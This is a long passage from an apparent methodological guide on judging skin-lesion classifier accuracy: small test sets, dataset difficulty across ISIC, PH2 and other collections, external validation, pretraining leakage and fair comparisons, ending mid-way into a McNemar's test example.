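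The average over the folds therefore describes a training procedure applied to 160 images of this kind. André and colleagues separate the uncertainty about a trained model from the uncertainty about a learning procedure, whose results also vary with the training images, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). A clinic about to use a classifier needs to know about the trained model.

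*Skin disease diagnosis using decision and feature level fusion of deep features* gives no interval for its 99.3% on PH2. One pass through 200 images can give 99.0% or 99.5% but not 99.3%, so the figure must come from something else, such as an average of repeated runs. If we treat 199 correct answers out of 200 as independent, the interval is 97.2% to 99.9%, though this is only a rough guide for the reasons above. The five highest accuracies in the paper's PH2 table lie between 98.9% and 99.3%, a difference of less than one image in 200, so their ranking has no practical meaning.

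A classifier trained entirely on other collections can be tested on all 200 PH2 images without leakage. The makers' website, PH² database, asks researchers who submit results to run their algorithms on the full set. The 2026 ensemble from the first section, which kept PH2 out of its development, classified 191 of the 200 correctly (95.5%). Here the interval, 91.7% to 97.6%, does apply to a finished classifier, but only for lesions like those at one Portuguese hospital.

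### The spread over folds or seeds

Many papers report accuracy with a ± figure. This is often the standard deviation over several training runs or folds, though readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval.

Suppose a team trains its network five times with different seeds, tests each version on the same 40 PH2 images, and gets 39, 39, 40, 39 and 39 right. It would report 98.0% ± 1.1%. But all five versions were tested on the same eight melanomas. If those happened to be easy, all five would score well and the spread would stay small. The spread shows how much the result depends on the random choices in training, not how much it would change with new patients. For that, the range of 87% to 99.6% from a single run is a much better guide.

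In cross-validation, each fold has different test images, so the spread in accuracy across folds partly reflects which lesions happened to be in each test set. That spread is for test sets of 40 images, while the published average is based on all 200. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 would correct for this if the folds were independent, but their models are trained on mostly the same images.

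The mistake is common. Christodoulou and colleagues found that none of the classification papers from MICCAI 2023 reported a standard deviation on an independent test set. The standard deviations that some papers did report were calculated over folds or training configurations, or by an unclear method.

In Varoquaux's *Cross-validation failure* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, accuracies from cross-validation were typically off by around 10 points in either direction. Varoquaux argues that errors this large are inherent in small samples. The formula likewise gives an interval of 10 points either way for about 70 independent cases and a true accuracy of 75%.

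### Why small studies often report higher accuracies

Accuracy measured on few test images can be too high or too low. Training on few images usually makes the classifier itself worse, because it learns from fewer examples of each diagnosis. We would therefore expect the accuracies reported by small studies to vary widely and to be somewhat lower on average.

*Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) compiled 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages from brain scans. Studies with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. This was clearest in predicting whether a patient with mild symptoms would get worse, the question that matters most to doctors. Among large studies, later ones did better than earlier ones, so the field was making progress, but the highest accuracies came from small studies.

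The evidence I would put beside this for skin lesions is weaker, because it comes from single papers. 

In *Skin disease diagnosis using decision and feature level fusion of deep features*, the method in which three networks vote had an accuracy of 99.2% on PH2, 96.1% on HAM10000 and 95.0% on ISIC 2019, whose training set is more than 100 times the size of PH2. Its balanced accuracy, a different measure, was 89.0% on the official ISIC 2018 test images. The three accuracies fall as the collections get larger, but the collections also differ in the number of diagnoses (three, seven and eight).

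Several things can produce the pattern.

**Selective reporting.** Journals and authors prefer to publish high accuracies, and small test sets produce more of them by luck. Suppose many teams have classifiers with a true accuracy of 85% and publish only if they measure at least 90%. With 40 test images, 26% of the teams would publish, and their published accuracies would average about 92%. With 1,500 test images, practically none would publish.

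*Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) shows how much accuracy can vary by chance on small test sets, which leaves lucky results to select from. The study tested one trained model on many random samples of people. On samples of 50, its accuracy averaged 66% but ranged from 48% to 88%. Direct evidence that lucky results are selected is harder to get. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a survey of 410 popular computer science papers, in which 97% of those that tested for significance reported a significant finding. It seems unlikely that so few ideas failed, so some failures may have gone unreported.

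**Repeated tuning.** The gain from picking the best version on the test images is larger on small sets. If 20 versions each had a true accuracy of 85% and made independent errors, the best would score about 94.5% on 40 images but about 86.7% on 1,500. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe a less obvious form of this problem, "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher keeps adjusting a method to raise its cross-validation average. They cite work in which this produced better-than-chance accuracy on random data.

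A small validation set can also lead researchers to choose a worse model. *Fast and Accurate Gigapixel Pathological Image Classification with Hierarchical Distillation Multi-Instance Learning* (2025), a paper on microscope slides, cut its validation set to a quarter of its size and kept the training and test sets the same. The validation scores hardly fell, but the models chosen with the smaller set did worse on the test images.

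All the PH2 images come from one hospital, which took them under the same conditions with the same instrument at 20× magnification. A network trained and tested on such images has less variation to handle than one that works with images from several clinics and cameras. Larger collections usually mix sources, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that the larger Alzheimer's studies were closer to real life.

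Leakage can also be a bigger problem in small collections, because teams are more tempted to enlarge them with altered copies of images. If they do this before the split, copies of the same image can end up in both the training and test sets.

An accuracy that came from luck, tuning or leakage would fall on new patients at the same hospital, while one that came from uniform images would hold up there but fall elsewhere. Readers can't tell which explanation applies from the published figure alone, so a very high accuracy on a few dozen images deserves less weight than its confidence interval suggests.

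### How much a lead of one point is worth

Rankings in comparison tables often depend on differences of a point or less. Varoquaux and Cheplygina tested whether such differences are meaningful in eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Each contest scored its entries on a public and a private test set. They estimated the noise in the scoring from how much the difference between the two scores varied across entries. In five contests, the noise was larger than the gap between the winner and the entry at the top 10% mark. In a sixth, scores fell by more than that gap from the public set to the private one. The winner's lead exceeded the noise in only the other two.

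Christodoulou and colleagues examined the same question in 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. Among the classification papers with a test set, the median set had 500 images, and the middle half ranged from 98 to 4,970. The best method's median lead over the next was one percentage point of accuracy.

They then estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the second-ranked method is really as good as the first or better, given the published results. It can't exceed 50%, since the first method scored higher. Only 43 classification papers gave enough information for the calculation. The probability was above 5% in 86% of them, and above 30% in 58%. For segmentation papers the shares were lower, at 53% and 25%, because each image provides many pixels' worth of information. The team concluded that a test set would need at least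 4,000 images, eight times the median test set size, to support a lead of 0.01 in accuracy.

The calculation depends on model congruence, the team's term for the share of images that both classifiers get right. Only images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. The table applies the team's formula, at different levels of congruence, to two classifiers that score 80% and 79% (400 and 395 correct answers) on the same 500 images.

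| Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Probability of a false claim | Images needed to bring it to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (errors unrelated) | 84 | 79 | 35% | 8,800 |
| 67% | 65 | 60 | 33% | 6,800 |
| 75% | 25 | 20 | 23% | 2,400 |
| 78% | 10 | 5 | 11% | 800 |

The lead is five images in every row, but it is more convincing when the classifiers disagree on 15 images than when they disagree on 163. The factor of eight is therefore not a fixed rule, and comparing two similar classifiers may take far fewer images.

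Papers almost never publish congruence, so Christodoulou and colleagues ran five network designs on 12 other medical imaging tasks, including some with dermoscopic images, and used the median, 67%. This is the weakest part of the risk estimate. Two classifiers with accuracies of 86% and 85%, for example, must both be right on at least 71% of the images, so 67% is impossible for them. In such cases the team used the nearest possible value, here 71%, which would mean that the two classifiers never misclassified the same image. Most classifiers tend to get difficult images wrong, so this substitution probably overstates the risk of a false claim for accurate ones. The team repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles of congruence, 47% and 83%, and still found a high risk in most papers. But 83% is also impossible when both accuracies are above about 91.5%.

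Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The formula allows only for chance in the choice of test images, and leaves out leakage, tuning on the test set and lucky training runs, all of which can create a false lead. The 86% is best read as a sign that most of these papers had too few test images for the leads they reported, not as a count of wrong claims.

This all assumes that both methods were scored on the same images, as they usually are within one paper. Someone who has the individual answers can count the disagreements directly. Accuracies from different papers usually come from different images, so the table's top row gives the uncertainty. Each paper would need about 8,800 test images to establish that 80% is better than 79%, which is more than the 8,238 in the official ISIC 2019 test set.

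## Judge how hard each set of images is

Larger test sets make accuracy estimates more precise, but they can still differ in difficulty. A classifier can score far lower on one hospital's images than on another's, even when both sets are large and the measure gives every diagnosis the same weight. The clearest example is ISIC's 2019 contest.

### The same classifiers on two sets of images

Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the contest's results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). Sixty-four teams submitted 129 sets of answers based on the images alone. The teams trained on images from HAM10000 and Barcelona, and ISIC tested them on 8,238 new images, mostly from the same sources. Combalia and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy separately for each source, so differences in class balance can't explain the gap between sources.

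The best entry scored 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. The median entry scored 68% and 49%, and its Barcelona score fell to 42% when the test included diagnoses that were missing from the training images. Across all entries, scores dropped by an average of 22.3 points from Vienna to Barcelona, with a standard deviation of 8.6.

The label "Vienna" is imprecise. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) reports 6,533 test images from Barcelona. The other 1,705 match the number of validation and test images in ISIC's 2018 diagnosis task, which came from Vienna, Queensland and four other countries.

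The gap looks smaller in AUC, which fell from 0.981 to 0.907 on average across the diagnoses. But AUC is the share of pairs, one image with the diagnosis and one without, that a classifier ranks correctly, so the share ranked wrongly rose almost fivefold, from 1.9% to 9.3%.

Almost half of the images used to train these classifiers came from the Barcelona hospital. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained six standard networks on Barcelona images alone and tested them on other images from the same collection. The best had a balanced accuracy of 46% on eight diagnoses. These networks were small and had fewer training images than the contest entries, but the result suggests that the Barcelona images are hard even for networks trained only on them.

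Combalia and colleagues also broke down the answers of the 25 best entries by image source. The table shows the average share of cases of each diagnosis that these entries recognised.

| Diagnosis | Barcelona | Queensland practice | Vienna, digital database | Four other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 70% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| Nevus | 74% | 73% | 88% | 92% |
| Benign keratosis | 42% | 75% | 78% | 80% |
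| Basal cell carcinoma | 81% | 87% | 89% | 84% |

Melanomas were about equally hard in all the sources, and the largest gap was in benign keratosis, a harmless growth. A paper that reported only melanoma sensitivity would show almost no difference between the sources, while one that reported balanced accuracy over all the diagnoses would show a gap of about 20 points. Melanoma sensitivity also doesn't measure false alarms, which differed between the sources too. The entries misclassified 11% of nevi as melanomas in the Barcelona and Queensland images, but 4% to 6% in the other two groups.

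### The 2018 contest and its unfamiliar clinics

ISIC's 2018 contest measured the effect of unfamiliar clinics more directly, because 316 of its test images came from institutions that had supplied no training images. Codella and colleagues found that most of the 141 entries had a lower balanced accuracy on those images, but the five highest-ranked entries all had a higher one.

| Place | Familiar institutions (1,196 images) | Other institutions (316 images) | Change, in points |
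|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 92.5% | +5.0 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 91.1% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 89.4% | +1.9 |
| 4 | 85.4% | 86.6% | +1.2 |
| 5 | 84.1% | 86.4% | +2.3 |

One explanation is that the 316 images were inherently easier, but most entries had adapted too closely to images from the training institutions to benefit. The five leaders also had higher AUCs for melanoma on the 316 images, which fits this explanation. Luck may also have contributed, because the ranking included the 316 images. With seven diagnoses, some classes must have been very small, so an entry that happened to get a few rare lesions right would have moved up.

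The direction of the change also depends on the measure. On plain accuracy, the fourth and fifth entries did worse on images from the unfamiliar institutions. A set of images therefore isn't equally hard for every classifier.

### Who the patients were, and why someone took the picture

The Hospital Clínic in Barcelona treats patients at high risk of melanoma and receives difficult cases from other centres in the region. HAM10000 includes many more routine cases, such as nevi from a mole-monitoring system.

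The 25 best entries in the 2019 contest recognised 99% of the nevi from that system, but only 73% of those from the Queensland practice, whose lesions in HAM10000 all have a tissue diagnosis. If one team tests on monitored moles and another on moles that looked suspicious enough to remove, the first team's specificity will probably be much higher, even if their classifiers are equally good.

The same entries recognised none of the melanomas from the monitoring system, though there were probably very few, as in HAM10000. Those melanomas may have looked like ordinary moles, or the networks may have learned to link images from that system with nevi, which make up 94% of its images in HAM10000.

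*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of patient selection in another way. Five networks were trained on the ISIC 2019 training images in five-fold cross-validation, and all five got the same 823 images wrong. If each network had made as many errors, but on random images, all five would have shared at most about three.

Of those 823 images, 254 came from HAM10000, and 245 of these had a tissue diagnosis. About 53% of HAM10000 images have a tissue diagnosis, so all five networks failed on roughly 4.6% of the biopsied images and 0.2% of the others. Part of the difference arises because the lesions without a biopsy are harmless and mostly nevi, which networks recognise well. Still, a test set limited to biopsied lesions is considerably harder.

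### Doubtful cases that never reach the test set

Collections also differ in which cases their makers left out. HAM10000's expert-opinion labels cover only lesions on which two dermatologists agreed, and the Barcelona team discarded images on which its reviewers disagreed. ISIC also excluded borderline melanocytic lesions, which fall between nevus and melanoma, from the 2019 contest. So even the harder of the two sources lacks some of the cases doctors find most difficult.

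These teams did not publish scores on the images they excluded, but the 823 shared errors, which make up 3.2% of the ISIC 2019 training images, allow a rough estimate of how much excluding images can raise accuracy. If ISIC had dropped those 823 images as too doubtful, a network with 85% accuracy would have scored 87.9% with no change to the network.

Dermatologists struggle with the same images. Cino and colleagues showed 190 of the difficult images, along with 80 that every network had classified correctly, to six dermatologists with more than 20 years of experience each. Their answers were right 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others. By majority vote, they caught 53% of the difficult melanomas and 90% of the easy ones. These two groups of images are extremes, so the gap between ordinary test sets should be smaller.

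If a paper reports how well dermatologists did on its test images, a low score suggests that the images were hard. This check is rough, because dermatologists differ in skill and may have had different information about the patients.

Cases can also drop out for reasons that seem unrelated to difficulty. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used SCIN, a public collection of photographs that people took of their own skin problems. Three dermatologists had reviewed each of the study's 318 initial cases, but the public files combine the diagnoses without showing which dermatologist made each one.

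Dolphin and Knowles used the confidence ratings to separate them. Each dermatologist had listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence marked the start of the next dermatologist's list. This worked for only 78 cases. If three dermatologists each gave one diagnosis with full confidence, confidence never rose, so the method tended to leave out the clear cases.

The 78 remaining cases had more diagnoses per case, lower confidence and less agreement than the 240 that dropped out. On the strictest measure, a dermatologist's first choice matched the consensus of the other two only 28.6% of the time. Dolphin and Knowles expect both the dermatologists and the three low- to mid-priced AI models they tested to agree more often on an easier sample, but they did not measure by how much.

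### Missing pigment, ink, hair and blur

Combalia and colleagues had research fellows label the 2019 test images for several features that might confuse a classifier. The table gives the share of images that the 25 best entries diagnosed correctly when each feature was present and when it was absent.

| Feature | True diagnosis | Images without the feature | Images with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
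| Lack of brown pigment | Nevus | 83% | 35% |
| Lack of brown pigment | Melanoma | 71% | 46% |
| Crust | Nevus | 82% | 35% |
| Hair over the lesion | Actinic keratosis | 56% | 36% |
| Hair over the lesion | Melanoma | 70% | 67% |
| Pen marks | Melanoma | 71% | 53% |
| Pen marks | Benign keratosis | 57% | 41% |
| Pen marks | Dermatofibroma | 66% | 74% |

The lesion itself has larger effects than the photography. Pigment is also one of the differences between HAM10000 and the Barcelona collection, which includes weakly pigmented lesions. Body site matters too, as the entries recognised 84% of nevi on the torso but only 34% of those on the head or neck. Lesions on nails and mucous membranes are probably too rare to explain much of the Barcelona gap, since only 3.5% of that hospital's training images show palms, soles, the mouth or the genitals.

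These comparisons are between different lesions, so they do not prove that the feature caused the errors. Doctors may have drawn on the skin around melanomas that were already harder to recognise. A better test would photograph the same lesion before and after someone marks it. Rulers are another suspected false cue because a network might learn to link them with cancer. Combalia and colleagues did not label rulers, so the contest provides no estimate of their effect.

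Differences in cameras seem to have a small effect where researchers have measured it. About 20% of the Barcelona images have a dark frame around the lesion. When Hernández-Pérez and colleagues cropped out the frames, the balanced accuracy of their six networks rose by 0.5 to 1.7 points, which is within the normal variation between folds. Blur explains only part of the difficulty. In the study by Cino and colleagues, dermatologists struggled with 18 of the 270 images because of poor quality. These were more common among the difficult images but could account for at most 9% of them.

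### Diagnoses missing from the training images

A classifier that can only choose among eight diagnoses will get every image of a ninth disease wrong. In the 2019 contest, teams could answer "none of these", but they had no official training images for that category. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues put 2,040 of the 6,533 Barcelona test images (31%) in it. These images include scars, inflamed skin, infections and secondary melanomas.

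These images can lower accuracy much more than balanced accuracy. A classifier that never answered "none of these" could have an accuracy of at most 69% on the Barcelona test images. Its balanced accuracy would fall by only one ninth, because the extra category is one of nine classes. That reduction would take the median Barcelona score from 49% to about 44%, close to the 42% that Combalia and colleagues report.

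The winning team tried to solve the problem by training on its own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, but its entry recognised only 1.6% of images from categories it had not been trained on. The average for all entries was 6%, while dermatologists recognised 26%.

The 25 best entries classified 47% of these images as malignant, most often as basal cell carcinoma, which is often pink, like scars and inflamed skin. Combalia and colleagues warn that these classifications could lead to many unnecessary biopsies. But 632 of the 2,040 images in the Barcelona list are non-primary melanomas, so calling them malignant would be right even if the exact diagnosis was wrong. The breakdown of the category by Combalia and colleagues has no group for these melanomas, so it's unclear how many of the malignant classifications were wrong.

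### Skin tone

The usual dermoscopic collections contain almost no dark skin, so accuracy on HAM10000 or PH2 does not show how well a classifier performs on it. To address this, Daneshjou and colleagues created Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) in 2022, a set of clinical photographs with tissue diagnoses and a wide range of skin tones. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) summarises their findings that AI systems did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on suitable images narrowed the gap.

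In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) pooled studies that reported results separately by skin type. The AUC was 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

Readers can't use that seven-point gap to correct results from other papers. If the darker-skinned patients in a study also had rarer diseases, some of the gap comes from the diseases. The skin types are also uncertain. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) says that the Fitzpatrick scale was not meant as a general measure of skin colour, and that researchers have questioned how valid and repeatable it is for this purpose.

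### Moving between collections of phone photographs

Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, trained five networks, plus two combinations of them, on PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs. They tested these models on a held-back part of PAD-UFES-20, on DDI, and on DermAI, a new collection of phone photographs from another Brazilian hospital. They also trained the same networks on DermAI. The table gives the average accuracy with six possible diagnoses.

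| Training images | Tested on PAD-UFES-20 | Tested on DermAI | Tested on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 80.4% | 41.5% |

Networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 lost 25 points when tested on DermAI, the other set of Brazilian phone pictures. Networks trained on DermAI lost only about nine points when tested on PAD-UFES-20. If DermAI were simply the harder set, the networks trained on it should have scored higher on PAD-UFES-20 than on DermAI. A network's score depends on its training images as well as on how hard the test images are.

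Some of these figures may be unreliable. The networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 averaged 16.7% accuracy on DDI, the same as random guessing among six diagnoses, and their average recall of 14.4% was worse than guessing. Hard images could explain these results, but so could a mistake in matching the labels of the two collections. Two of the networks also have identical recall, precision and F1-score on PAD-UFES-20 but different accuracies, so the results table may contain a copying error.

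The 80.4% on DermAI may be too high. Bezerra and colleagues describe 3,401 images of 200 lesions, about 17 per lesion, and don't mention keeping all images of a lesion together when they split the data. Their class counts are also inconsistent, since the listed melanomas and carcinomas total 649 but they report 608 malignant images. The split doesn't affect the 49.8%, because those networks were trained on a different collection.

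Tjiu and Lu found a similar pattern across studies, with a pooled AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone use. But each figure comes from different studies that tested different classifiers, so the comparison has the same weakness as a table of accuracies from different papers.

### What "external" should mean

Researchers often call a test set "external" to suggest that the test was demanding. The word should mean that the test images came from clinics that supplied no training images. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* trained on HAM10000 and called the ISIC 2018 test set external. But 79% of the test images came from the two institutions that supplied HAM10000, so the test mostly used new lesions from the same institutions.

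Their model's balanced accuracy was 76.4% on held-back lesions from HAM10000 and 72.2% on the ISIC 2018 test set. Readers can't tell from this drop of about four points how the model would do at a new hospital. The team could have checked this by reporting results separately for the 316 images from other institutions, as Codella and colleagues did in 2018.

The next table shows that an external test isn't always harder than a test on images from familiar clinics. The rows use different measures, so their scores aren't comparable. The last row comes from *MDSkin-Net*, in which Li, Bedros and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on the official ISIC 2017 training images.

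| Classifier | First test set | Second test set | Had the second set's clinics supplied training images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, best entry (balanced accuracy) | Vienna, 82.0% | Barcelona, 58.8% | Yes |
| ISIC 2018, winner (balanced accuracy) | Familiar institutions, 87.5% | Other institutions, 92.5% | No |
| Distillation model of 2026 (balanced accuracy) | HAM10000, 76.4% | ISIC 2018, 72.2% | Yes, for 79% of the images |
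| Networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 (average accuracy) | PAD-UFES-20, 74.6% | DermAI, 49.8% | No |
| MDSkin-Net (AUC for melanoma) | ISIC 2017, 0.883 | PH2, 0.978 | No |

A paper that reports an external test should therefore name the clinics and describe their patients. It also helps to check whether the camera, the diagnoses and the reasons for taking the pictures differed between clinics, because a second specialist clinic with the same kind of dermatoscope may be external and still very similar to the first.

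### Why no formula turns a PH2 score into an ISIC score

If PH2 were easier than ISIC 2017 by the same amount for every classifier, readers could subtract that amount from every PH2 score. MDSkin-Net is a good test because it had never trained on PH2 images. Its melanoma sensitivity was 52.1% on ISIC 2017 and 80.0% on PH2, and its specificity was 94.8% on ISIC 2017 and 98.1% on PH2. If melanomas made up 20% of both sets, its accuracy would be 86.3% on ISIC 2017 and 94.5% on PH2, a gap of 8.2 points.

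Li and colleagues also list results for MB-DCNN, an older network trained on additional images. The same calculation gives it 87.7% on ISIC 2017 and 88.5% on PH2, a gap of 0.8 points. Subtracting 8.2 points from its PH2 score would therefore underestimate its ISIC 2017 score by 7.4 points. MB-DCNN also has a higher melanoma AUC than MDSkin-Net on ISIC 2017 (0.903 against 0.883) but a lower one on PH2 (0.956 against 0.978).

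Even small changes to one network alter the gap. Li and colleagues trained three versions of MDSkin-Net that differed only in how strongly they pushed the network to focus on the lesion.

| Version | Melanoma AUC on PH2 | Average AUC on ISIC 2017 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance towards the lesion | 0.913 | 0.849 | 6.4 |
| Guidance in the deepest layer | 0.934 | 0.864 | 7.0 |
| Guidance in all layers | 0.951 | 0.854 | 9.8 |

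These gaps are partly due to chance. The AUC on PH2 had a standard deviation of up to 3.4 points between training runs, and PH2 has only 40 melanomas. But the versions also rank differently on the two sets, so choosing the version with the best PH2 score would not have given the best one for ISIC 2017.

The images partly explain the gap. PH2 contains only melanomas and nevi from one hospital, while ISIC 2017 also has seborrheic keratoses, which can look like melanomas. How much this matters depends on how well a classifier tells keratoses from melanomas, which its PH2 score doesn't measure.

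In the equation from the first section, the second bracket is the change in one classifier's accuracy from one set of images to another. A conversion formula would work only if that change were the same for every classifier, but here it is 0.8 points for one network and 8.2 for another. Measuring the change for a given classifier requires running it on both sets, which makes converting its score unnecessary.

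## Run the classifiers on the same test images

A head-to-head comparison scores several classifiers on the same test images under the same rules, so none of them benefits from an easier test set or a more favourable class balance. Most of the work is in the choices made before scoring, which can unintentionally favour a team's own classifier.

### Write down the question and the measure

The team first writes a sentence that names the patients, the kind of image and the possible answers, such as "find melanomas among pigmented lesions that a dermatologist has photographed through a dermatoscope". Before running any classifier on the test images, it also chooses one measure to decide the comparison. In ISIC's 2018 contest, the fourth-placed entry had the best accuracy and AUC among the top five, so choosing the measure after seeing the results could have changed the winner.

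The team should also state how large a lead would matter in practice, because this determines how many test images it needs.

### Pick test images that no classifier has seen

The test images must be free of leakage for every classifier in the comparison, not only the team's own. ISIC has published the diagnoses for the test images from its 2016 to 2018 contests, so a team can calculate any measure on them, but other teams may already have tuned on them. ISIC withholds the diagnoses for 2019 and 2020, which protects those images from leakage, but a team gets back only a summary score.

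A team that makes its own test set should split the images by patient or lesion and publish the list of image numbers, so that later teams can add their classifiers to the comparison.

### Three ways to get a rival's answers

| Source of the rival | What the team does | What the result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Downloads the finished network and runs it | How well this classifier does on these images | The network may have trained on the test images |
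| Published code | Trains the rival again on its own training images | How well the method learns from these images | The team may handle someone else's code badly |
| Contest with hidden diagnoses | Submits its answers and reads the leaderboard | How the submitted systems rank, whatever they trained on | The leaderboard doesn't show which images each system got right |

Whether the classifiers also need the same training images depends on what the team wants to compare. To compare two methods, such as network designs or ways of training, the team has to train both on the same images. Otherwise, one could score higher just because it had more training images. Finished products, which a clinic could start using right away, can have different training data, because the clinic cares how well a product works, not how many images it was trained on.

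Many comparison tables mix comparisons of finished classifiers with comparisons of methods. Li and colleagues trained MDSkin-Net only on the ISIC 2017 contest's images and tested it on the official test set. They acknowledge that some of the earlier methods in their table used random 7:3 splits or extra images from the ISIC archive. A network trained on extra images can be compared fairly as a finished classifier if its team tested it on the official set, but the comparison is weak evidence of whose method is better. A score from a random split isn't comparable for either purpose.

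Dolphin and Knowles compared three finished products, all general AI models, on 78 cases of skin problems. They gave the models the same photographs and instructions, and graded them by the same rules as the dermatologists. For each case, they held out each of the three dermatologists in turn and graded that dermatologist and the models against the other two. If the held-out dermatologist had listed two diagnoses, each model could also list only two.

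The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, matched the other two dermatologists' top diagnosis 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the held-out dermatologist. On the loosest measure, any overlap with either dermatologist's list, the model scored 68.4% and the held-out dermatologist 74.4%. Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details lowered Gemini's score on all four measures and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's on all four, so each result applies to a model together with its instructions and inputs.

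Scoring every model by the same rules can still favour some over others. The models answered in free text, and a program matched their answers to the dataset's 370 conditions. It matched all the diagnoses from Gemini and GPT-4o-mini but only 89.4% of Claude's, which were often more specific. Unmatched answers counted as wrong.

### Networks that may have seen the test images before

Many teams now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images, usually without labels, and adapt it to their own task. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, introduced one called PanDerm, which they pretrained on 2,149,706 skin images, including 352,034 of the 401,059 public training images from ISIC's 2024 contest. If a team held back a random fifth of the 401,059 images to test PanDerm, about 88% of the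 test images would have been in PanDerm's pretraining set.

This exposure is milder than ordinary leakage because PanDerm's pretraining included the images without their diagnoses. The model could not memorise the diagnoses, but it may still process these images better than new ones. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect, because they would have to pretrain PanDerm again without the test images, and more than half of its pretraining images are private.

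The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that splitting the test set by patient does not show that the test images were absent from pretraining. It is safer to test on images taken after the pretraining data was collected. The review's example is Prov-GigaPath, a model for microscope slides, whose pretraining data came from before March 2023. One of the model's tests used data collected after that date from 403 patients with colorectal cancer.

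*UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, has a table showing which models were pretrained on which of its test datasets. The table leaves out three models because their makers did not list their data. A team could make the same table for skin images, marking each entry yes, no or unknown.

In *ADAPT*, Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026) removed the overlap before pretraining. They grouped near-identical images from the ISIC archive and deleted every group that contained a validation or test image, which left 121,186 images. They pretrained their own network and three competing networks on these images. They also tested PanDerm and other networks with published weights, whose pretraining images they could not filter. Their filter may also have missed some photographs of test lesions taken from a different angle or distance, because it grouped only near-identical images.

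### Give every classifier the same tuning effort

A team usually knows its own network better than rival networks and may have spent months adjusting it. If it then trains the rivals once with default settings, part of its network's lead comes from the extra effort. In a fair comparison, the team tries the same number of settings for each network, chooses the best settings using the same validation images, and trains each final version the same number of times with different random seeds.

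Using the same settings for every network is simpler but can still favour one of them. Cassidy and colleagues trained each of four networks twice on ISIC images, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the networks' balanced accuracy on the ISIC 2018 diagnosis test set.

| Network | Random start | ImageNet start | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 43.6% | 56.5% | 12.9 |
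| ResNet101 | 41.0% | 49.5% | 8.5 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 36.8% | 62.1% | 25.3 |
| VGG19 | 27.9% | 32.2% | 4.3 |

EfficientNetB0 ranked third of the four networks when training started from random weights and first when it started from ImageNet weights. Both comparisons treated the networks equally, but if a team had tried only one set of starting weights, its choice of weights would have changed which network it judged best.

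*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) avoided tuning altogether. It compared four pretrained networks by keeping their weights fixed and training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each network's outputs. The split by patient, the probe's settings and the statistical procedure were the same for all four. Only the image preparation differed, because each network had learned from images with a particular colour scaling. No network gained from extra tuning, but the fixed probe settings could still suit some networks better than others, because the networks' outputs ranged from 512 to 2,048 numbers per image.

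*SkinGPT-X* (2026) compares its own system with four others that were not prepared equally. PanDerm had extra training on each dataset, while three general AI models picked the most likely diagnosis from a list without extra training. SkinGPT-X outperformed all four. Its lead over the general models is useful to someone who would use them without further training, but it doesn't show how they would have done with the training PanDerm received.

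### Set the thresholds, then score once

The team sets each classifier's threshold on the validation images, for example at the point where the classifier finds 95% of melanomas. Setting the threshold on the test images would let the team pick whichever value happened to work best there.

A threshold chosen on a small validation set is imprecise. If a classifier finds 38 of 40 validation melanomas, its true sensitivity at that threshold could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Two classifiers with thresholds set for 95% sensitivity can therefore have quite different sensitivities on the test set. Comparing their AUCs as well shows whether one ranks lesions better or merely has a lower threshold.

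Each classifier then runs on the test images once. If a programming error forces a second run, the team should report both. The results file needs a row for each image, with its number, patient, lesion, hospital and true diagnosis, and every classifier's scores. The team can calculate all the measures and statistical tests from this file. The report should give the results for each diagnosis and each hospital, with the number of images used for each result, since a classifier can lead overall only because it does better at one hospital or on a harmless diagnosis.

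### McNemar's test for accuracy

Suppose two classifiers run on the same 1,000 images, each showing a different lesion. A gets 90.0% right and B gets 88.5% right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Only the 65 images on which one classifier was right and the other wrong help to separate them. If A and B were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how surprising a split of 40 to 25 would be:

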